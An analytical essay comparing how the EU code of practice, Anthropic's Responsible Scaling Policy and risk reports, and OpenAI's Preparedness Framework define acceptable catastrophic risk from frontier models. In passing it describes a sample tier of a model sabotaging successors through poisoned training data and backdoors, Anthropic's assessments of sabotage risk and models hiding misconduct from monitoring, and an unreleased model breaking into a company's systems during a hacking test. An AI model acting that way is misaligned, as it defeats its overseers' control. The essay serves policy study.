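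The second draft included a common scale for risk tiers. If every company had placed its "unacceptable" tier on that scale, outsiders could have seen which companies tolerated more risk. The drafters removed the scale from the third draft because it "contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define tiers in different ways. Their objection was reasonable, since one company might have measured its tiers in euros and another in laboratory steps. But in the final text they took away much of that flexibility by requiring every tier to include capabilities, and they did not restore the scale.

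The drafters also explained some of their other changes. They narrowed compulsory tiers to selected risks because stakeholders had said that tiers might not suit the rest. The third draft still required numerical safety margins where possible, although the drafters noted in it that setting such margins was "still a developing practice". They dropped the requirement in the final text. The second draft had included performance indicators, such as a target that 100% of identified risks should have an unacceptable tier. The drafters dropped all the indicators in the third draft and wrote that several were open to gaming.

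The first draft of the code would have required a company's Model Report to match what the company had used internally for its decision. The second draft dropped this requirement. Some respondents had found it onerous, and the drafters accepted that it might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. A company must now give its reasons in the report, but the report need not be the document on which its executives decided, so the AI Office may learn less from it.

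The third draft also included two sample tiers, which the drafters used to illustrate structure but did not endorse. One described a model that can fully automate cyberattacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. The drafters added that the required security measures "do not yet exist". The other described a model that sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and inserting back doors. Neither tier included a likelihood. The sabotage tier would probably not suffice under the final text, because it describes a model's behaviour rather than a capability.

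No such notes accompany the final text, so the reasons for its largest changes are unclear. The drafters stopped requiring companies to name a tier at which risk is unacceptable. Companies must instead name a tier that the model has not reached, which is a weaker requirement because reaching it might only trigger another filter. The drafters also stopped letting companies define a tier by risk alone. A possible motive appears in the third draft, where they narrowed the forecasting duty to cover capabilities rather than tiers, after stakeholders told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. In their statement on publication, they mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

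The final text also lets a company stop once it has found a risk acceptable, even if another safeguard would be cheap, and this may matter as much. British nuclear operators have to keep working on a risk even when it is below the upper figure of Target 9. The third draft had a weaker version of this duty, which required a company that found a risk acceptable to consider whether the remaining risk warranted more mitigation.

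The final text is stricter than the drafts in a few places. It makes clear that a risk estimate must cover both probability and severity, whereas the third draft listed a compilation of test results as a possible outcome of risk estimation. It also adds the overall risk to what companies must judge. Companies may now proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, whereas the third draft committed them to using the comparison with their criteria "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed.

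### Two companies that both satisfy Measure 4.1

Suppose Alder has a competitor, Birch, whose model is equally capable. Alder's board would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to an attack killing more than 1,000 people, while Birch's board would tolerate a 1 in 100 chance. Neither board has made its figure a formal criterion, so neither company describes it in its framework.

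| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the board would tolerate | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| Lower tier | Novices complete 5 of 10 steps | Novices complete 5 of 10 steps |
| Upper tier | Novices complete 9 of 10 steps | Novices complete 9 of 10 steps |
| Test result | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Added risk before safeguards | 4.5% a year | 4.5% a year |
| Attempts that the filters must stop | 99.9% | 90% |
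| Added risk after safeguards | 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000 | 0.45%, or about 1 in 220 |
| Estimate in the Model Report | "Unlikely", "high" impact | "Unlikely", "high" impact |

The residual risk is the 4.5% multiplied by the share of attempts that get through, which is a thousandth for Alder and a tenth for Birch. Birch therefore accepts a hundred times as much risk as Alder, even though both companies have the same safety margin, because each company's residual risk is slightly less than half of what its board would tolerate.

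Both companies can address each point of Measure 4.1. Their tiers are based on capabilities, are measurable, and include one that the model has not reached. Each company treats a model in the lower tier as acceptable once its filters meet the standard, and each handles the other risks and the overall risk similarly. Each argues that its filters leave little danger, and Birch can do so sincerely because it considers 1 in 220 low. Their frameworks need only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, so both might write that robust filters will block requests for help with weapons.

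The AI Office would have some means of telling the two apart. Model Reports must describe the safeguards and their limitations, so officials might well see that Birch's filters let through a hundred times as many attempts. They could object that such filters are not "sufficiently robust" under Measure 5.1, or that Birch's framework falls short of the state of the art, which the code also requires. But they would then be comparing Birch with the rest of the industry rather than with an acceptable level of risk, so Birch would look normal if every company used filters that stopped 90% of attempts.

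METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, and warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". METR also cautioned that the template might not fully comply with the code. Even so, people who know these policies well had filled in the headings the code calls for and did not think the result made a model safe enough.

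### Drawing the line in advance

The best argument for these rules is their timing. A company that decides what is acceptable only when a finished model is waiting for release has a strong incentive to find that model acceptable. Under Measure 1.1, a company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. Every update needs a changelog with reasons and a date. If Birch saw its model complete 6 steps and then moved its lower tier from 5 steps to 7, the AI Office would have both versions of the framework.

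Capability tiers may serve this purpose better than a numerical limit. Every input to a risk estimate is uncertain, so a company eager to release a model can talk itself into lowering the estimate from 0.02% to 0.009%, but it can't as easily change how many steps the novices completed. The drafters call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

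But a company that sets its own criteria can make them loose from the start. Birch never needs to change its criteria, since they already allow what it wants to do. The protection against late changes is also weaker than it appears. A company will usually know most of its test results two weeks before release, and Measure 1.3 does not forbid it from raising a tier shortly before launch, as long as it records and justifies the change.

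Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* made a related complaint about the third draft. It found the draft's requests fairly sensible but thought the drafters had put off the toughest questions. It counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section and asked who would decide what the word meant. The final text's glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best method at the time. Companies therefore collectively set much of the standard by which the AI Office judges each of them.

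The AI Office could still set a level without waiting for a new code. Signatories accept that they must read the chapter in accordance with any guidance the office issues on the AI Act, and the drafters urged it to keep issuing guidance. If that guidance named an unacceptable level of biological risk, Birch would find its 1 in 220 much harder to defend. The second draft provided for guidance on this point, but that clause was dropped, so the office would have to rely on a general sentence in the recitals.

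## Anthropic: from required safeguards to published risk reports

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026. For more than two years Anthropic promised to keep risk below "acceptable levels" without giving a figure for them. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and began publishing reports in which it rates the risk from its models in words such as "very low".

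### Safeguards matched to capabilities

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. A capability threshold determined when a model needed stronger protection, and an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard determined what that protection had to achieve.

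| What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 standards for deployment and security |
| Substantially boost the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had not yet written |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are down to "acceptable levels" |
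| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

The ASL-3 standards required Anthropic's safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and its security to protect the model weights against thieves without state backing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the following February, summarises a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with internet access but no Claude scored 25% on the graders' scale, and participants with Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. The ratio was about 2.5, below the ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for this trial. Anthropic applied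 the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

That decision was cautious, since every plan in the trial contained critical failures. But the 2.8 is a ratio of test scores, so readers cannot infer from it what chance of an attack Anthropic would tolerate.

Anthropic wrote that the required safeguards were meant to reduce risk to "acceptable levels" and that it had weighed risks and benefits when choosing them, but it did not publish how it weighed them. In practice, a risk became acceptable once the matching safeguards were in place, however much risk remained.

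This also meant that Anthropic could change the level of risk it accepted by changing a safeguard. In version 2.2 it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy page. Anthropic now accepted a greater risk of theft by its own staff, but outsiders could not tell how much greater.

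### A comparison with other industries' limits

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to work out what probability Anthropic's thresholds implied. They also compared the first version of Anthropic's policy with the British government's 2023 guidance. Each of the four researchers picked six practices from the guidance that seemed essential to any such policy. They kept the eight that at least two of them had picked, merged two that concerned thresholds, and judged the policy on the resulting seven without giving scores.

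For thresholds, the IAPS researchers could take the severity from Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The likelihood required more inference. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would need ASL-4 safeguards once AI became "the primary source of risk" in a major area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. They then used a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that put the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people, without AI, at over 1%. On this reading, AI could add about one percentage point to that yearly chance before a model counted as ASL-4.

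The researchers compared Anthropic's implied 1% with limits from a 2016 survey of "societal risk", which covers single events that kill many people. The highest tolerated chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The strictest came from Czech rules for hazardous facilities. Anthropic's figure is a hundred times the loosest limit, so the researchers concluded that the company's thresholds were probably above the range.

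The conclusion depends on one tentative threshold and one uncertain estimate of the baseline. It also compares two kinds of risk, because a limit such as Target 9 applies to residual risk, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerned risk before safeguards.

The comparison is still informative, because a model just short of the ASL-4 threshold would have been released with ASL-3 safeguards. Those safeguards would have had to remove 99% of the added risk to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. They might have done so, but Anthropic had set no such target for them.

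The IAPS researchers also objected that a threshold defined relative to other risks moves when those risks change, a problem that doesn't depend on their estimate. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before it triggered ASL-4. A company could also choose whichever published baseline suited it. The researchers recommended an absolute limit instead, such as a 0.01% chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. They tentatively proposed setting the ASL-4 threshold within the range of other industries' limits and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower, though they thought a government or industry body should eventually decide.

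By version 2.2, Anthropic had replaced the "primary source of risk" wording with thresholds based on capabilities rather than probabilities. The IAPS researchers had also complained that experts could easily disagree about what counted as a "significant increase" in risk, which was the test for ASL-3 in the first version. The corresponding threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to "significantly help" would-be attackers.

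### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company revised it four times in the next five months. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. The old policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

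A second reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The new policy still has capability thresholds, but each now comes with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to take the first set regardless of what other companies do. The second set is what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", and Anthropic does not commit to these measures on its own. For models that could help novices with known chemical or biological weapons, for instance, the company promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. It had expected to require security against theft by states for more advanced models, but now only recommends this for the industry.

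These recommendations are the closest the policy comes to a limit on risk. At the threshold for known weapons, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This test concerns likelihood with safeguards in place, but Anthropic puts no figure on "significantly". Anthropic has also become vaguer about severity. In 2023 it mentioned thousands of deaths, but version 3.4 uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

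Anthropic's policy is more specific about novel weapons. Version 3.4 lowered the severity threshold from damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, as set in version 3.0, to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. To meet the threshold, a model must also be able to stand in for a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

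Most of the other revisions concerned oversight and publication. In version 3.2, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A separate compliance framework covers laws that have their own definitions of catastrophe.

### The dispute over pausing

The old commitment not to train or deploy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that moving away from this implied commitment was the rewrite's biggest change. In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which it could do without a policy.

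Version 3.4 retains a conditional promise to delay in an appendix. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise would not apply in a close race, which Anthropic expects and gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

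The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. The first version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

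Williams and Freund think this footnote made all the commitments conditional in principle, but they also write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct people who took it that way. The first sentence of the policy describes a public commitment without mentioning any exception, so the footnote is a weak defence.

Their view of the rewrite was at first "rather negative" but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise and used the exception instead, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred a company that openly admitted it might go ahead. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing high risk in a report would attract less attention than breaking a promise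 to pause. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without publishing more in return, and argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

The change matters for risk acceptance even if Anthropic would never have paused. Under version 2.2, the company was supposed to have a level of risk it would not exceed, although nobody outside knew what that level was. Under version 3, it has not committed to any such level.

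This is hard to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which contains the promise to stop. Anthropic could reply that it published its change of approach and the reasons for it, as the Seoul text allows, and that it considers its present risks low. But companies also promised at Seoul to set out in advance what they would do if the risk became too high, and Anthropic now says its response would depend on its competitors.

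### Moving the AI research threshold

Anthropic rewrote another threshold as its models approached it. Under version 2.2, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher would have required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. By February 2026, tests could no longer clearly show that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of this threshold. The model scored 0.613 on one set of internal research tasks, above the 0.6 limit that the tests' designer had chosen for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

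Anthropic instead relied partly on a survey that asked 16 technical employees whether the model, with better tools, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They cited its inability to manage itself through a week of loosely defined work, among other weaknesses. On 10 February Anthropic announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

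Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and left a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic would no longer have to write the case when a model equaled an entry-level researcher. The old threshold disappeared at about the time it might have started to apply. This doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the threshold because a model was near it, since the argument about competitors applies to the whole rewrite.

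In version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold can also be crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and this seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means that a year brings as much progress as two years did before. If models had been improving ninefold a year (measured by how much they would have to be scaled up to get the same gain), the new rate would be about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

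In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed this threshold, though less confidently than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

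Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to stop only where it has a clear lead. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and an outside review of its reports. It also writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

### Grades in place of figures

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. The company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat, assess its overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that overall risk. Anthropic states on its policy page that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

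The first report, from February 2026, gives four overall grades.

| Threat | Grade | Main grounds for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it, raising the odds of a later catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, limited ability to hide misconduct, monitoring |
| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | "Very low" | Limited capabilities |
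| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Safeguards on the stronger models, limited capabilities in the others |
| Better-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Limited capabilities |

Anthropic does not define the grades or attach probabilities to them. They rank the risks, but a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, or whether it refers to a year or to the lifetime of a model. The wording is also inconsistent, since a sentence below the summary table describes the risk from all four threats as "low", including the three that the table grades as "very low".

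The report does give numbers for other things, such as test scores and an estimate of how often attackers could find a working way around the safeguards. In a footnote that comes closer, Anthropic explains that it is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. That is a relative increase, and the company does not state the starting point. A 50% increase would add 1 in 2,000 if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 20 if it were 1 in 10.

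Anthropic may have better numbers than it publishes. It explains in an appendix that it chooses which threats to study partly by expected damage, which is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its size. It "sometimes" estimates this roughly and otherwise reasons informally. For automated research, it writes that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. That is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but Anthropic could publish the range of its staff's views.

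Anthropic also applies each grade to two kinds of risk. The first is marginal risk, which it defines as the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models. The second is what it calls "absolute" risk, the risk from the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten such developers each added an equal and independent risk, the industry's risk would be roughly ten times that of one company, yet both would be graded "very low", so a risk could change greatly without its grade changing.

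Anthropic had already given the same grade, "very low", before and after a rise in risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models in the summer of 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". In the spring of 2026, Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found the risk very low but higher than for previous models, according to the online notes *Autonomy Threat Models*.

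Outside reviewers can test the reasoning behind a grade, even if they cannot test the level of risk it states. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research, one of the original text and one anticipating changes to it. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version and had asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was "very low". Someone could accept this criticism of the argument and still agree with the grade. Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

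### A cost-benefit test instead of a limit

The grades are estimates of the level of risk, and Anthropic has not named a grade that would stop a release. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

Even a finding of "high" risk would not automatically stop a release, though it would make proceeding harder. Version 3.4 covers the case where Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small contribution plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The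 company also promises to acknowledge openly when its models pose significant risks.

The decision depends instead on whether the benefits justify the risk. In February Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business at the frontier allowed it to do useful things such as safety research, advising policymakers and offering discounts to non-profit organisations. It did not put a value on these benefits, and without a probability it had no figure for the expected harm.

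The grades also left out the possibility that Anthropic, by building powerful models, may speed up other developers, who can copy its methods or attract investment because of its success. The company calls this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk, and does not know whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall.

Anthropic came close to stating what risk it accepts when it applied the test to novel weapons, the threat with the worst grade. It had not extended its strongest filters to all uses of its models that might help with such weapons, because doing so could obstruct valuable life sciences research. It was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to "very low" would do society more good than harm. In effect, it would tolerate a "low" risk of a catastrophe worse than COVID-19, at least for now, rather than block that research.

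Anthropic asks only whether a safeguard's benefit exceeds its cost. This is a looser test than the one British nuclear operators face, which requires them to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

### The grades of August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the new name for the sabotage threat) from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing its AI development more broadly.

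It is unclear whether Anthropic thinks the risk from automated research has gone up. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the grade as staying at "low", though with noticeably less conviction. The February table has "very low", which would make "low" an increase, but in the text of the same section Anthropic called the risk "low for the time being". Anthropic never defined either grade, so the two readings are about equally defensible.

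Anthropic also revised its February grade for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had graded that risk "very low but not negligible", largely because of filters that block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic did not know about this gap when it issued the February grade. According to the blog commentary, this threat was one of two that moved up in severity in August, and neither rose above "low".

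In its February report, Anthropic had said that an outage of its filters would be worse than a period in which attackers had a reliable way around them, and that it expected outages to be rare. The gap affected contractors rather than the general public, so it probably added much less risk than a general failure would have. Readers cannot tell from a grade how much risk it added. If Anthropic had published an estimate with its assumptions, readers could have adjusted the assumption about the filters and seen how much the estimate changed.

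The new reports deserve some credit for making the gap public. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of them, but after reading the August edition he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing a good deal of alarming information that it could have withheld. Version 3.4 requires the company to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards and discuss what they mean for the overall level of risk, but the company has not set a level at which such a lapse would require it to withdraw a model.

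## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: capability levels paired with safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind built their frameworks on the kind of rule that Anthropic loosened in 2026. Each company names dangerous capabilities in advance and promises not to release a model that has them until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In September 2026, it applied this test for the first time to a model in its most dangerous class.

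### Three categories and two levels

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on the EU code and Californian law. The framework covers three "tracked categories" of capability, each with two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
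| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
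| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release and strong security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level, so for all three categories it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had.

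Under the simpler rule in the 2023 version, OpenAI would not release any model above "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI applied this rule by rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, even though the rule looks like a limit on residual risk, stated in words. In 2025, OpenAI called this approach "flawed". It dropped the grades "low" and "medium" and now judges the safeguards themselves.

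OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion risks because it thought they did not fit its definition of severe harm. Three months later, the EU code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess.

### A severity without a likelihood

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a usable definition of severity, and it is more precise than the "plain meaning" of catastrophe that Anthropic now relies on.

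The framework has no matching statement of likelihood. To track a category, OpenAI must identify a plausible route from the capability to severe harm, which shows only that the harm could happen. For the High biological threshold, the framework describes the danger as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents. Like Anthropic's 50% figure for sabotage, this is a relative increase with no stated baseline, so it does not specify a level of risk.

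OpenAI uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" for the likelihood that matters most, the one that remains after safeguards. Minimising a risk means reducing it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier, at a point it does not specify.

OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising the risk means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, disagreed: "That doesn't really say anything". It pointed out that this standard sounds right for any dangerous capability, so it doesn't specify what the High level in particular requires.

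The criticism of the standard is fair but leaves out the procedure around it. OpenAI staff must list the ways a release could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They must then choose how to measure each safeguard, set an "efficacy threshold" for it, and assess the residual risk. All this goes into an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI gives examples of suitable measures, such as how much effort hired attackers need to get past a filter and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered weakness, but it does not publish thresholds for them. Even with the thresholds, readers could not work out the level of risk without knowing the number of attempts, as with the invented developer's 99.8% filter.

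### Who accepts the remaining risk

A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the reports and recommends whether to go ahead. It can endorse the safeguards, find them insufficient or ask for more evidence. OpenAI's leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Under the framework, that person is responsible for "accepting any residual risks".

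The advisory group has little power to resist the leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can reject its advice or decide without it. A committee of the board oversees the process and may reverse a decision.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the framework assigns the final judgement to the leadership, not to that team.

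### If a competitor releases without safeguards

Another developer might release a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements in that case, but only after rigorously confirming what has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk" of severe harm.
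- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

There is a reasonable case for the clause. Strict filters on one model achieve little if attackers can use an equally capable model without them, and filters also hinder legitimate users such as biologists and security researchers.

These conditions amount to a marginal-risk test in which the least careful developer sets the baseline. Suppose OpenAI requires filters that stop 99.8% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. The third condition would let OpenAI lower its requirement to 60%. Only the first condition could prevent this, and it gets easier to meet as the competitor's safeguards get weaker, because attackers whom OpenAI turns away can use the competitor's model instead. The test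 also loosens the promise in clause IV of the Seoul commitments, since the ceiling on residual risk can rise with the risk that other developers create.

Competitors can also affect the decision without the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one of the four things it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to acknowledge publicly when it adjusts the safeguards it requires, but not when a higher baseline helps persuade the group that the existing safeguards are enough.

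OpenAI's published reasons for releasing its first Critical model do not rely on the clause.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills.

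OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. In it, the company also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it released the model two days later.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but not entirely consistent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, staff gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful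 attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI cautiously adopted the more alarming interpretation.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule about halting. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Development therefore slowed, and parts of it stopped, but it did not halt altogether. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it did.

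In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, and that update would have been the natural place for a Critical standard. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The nearest thing to a standard is a passage in *Path to Astra*, which requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking well-defended targets, and to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI did not put a number on "robustly" or "rapidly".

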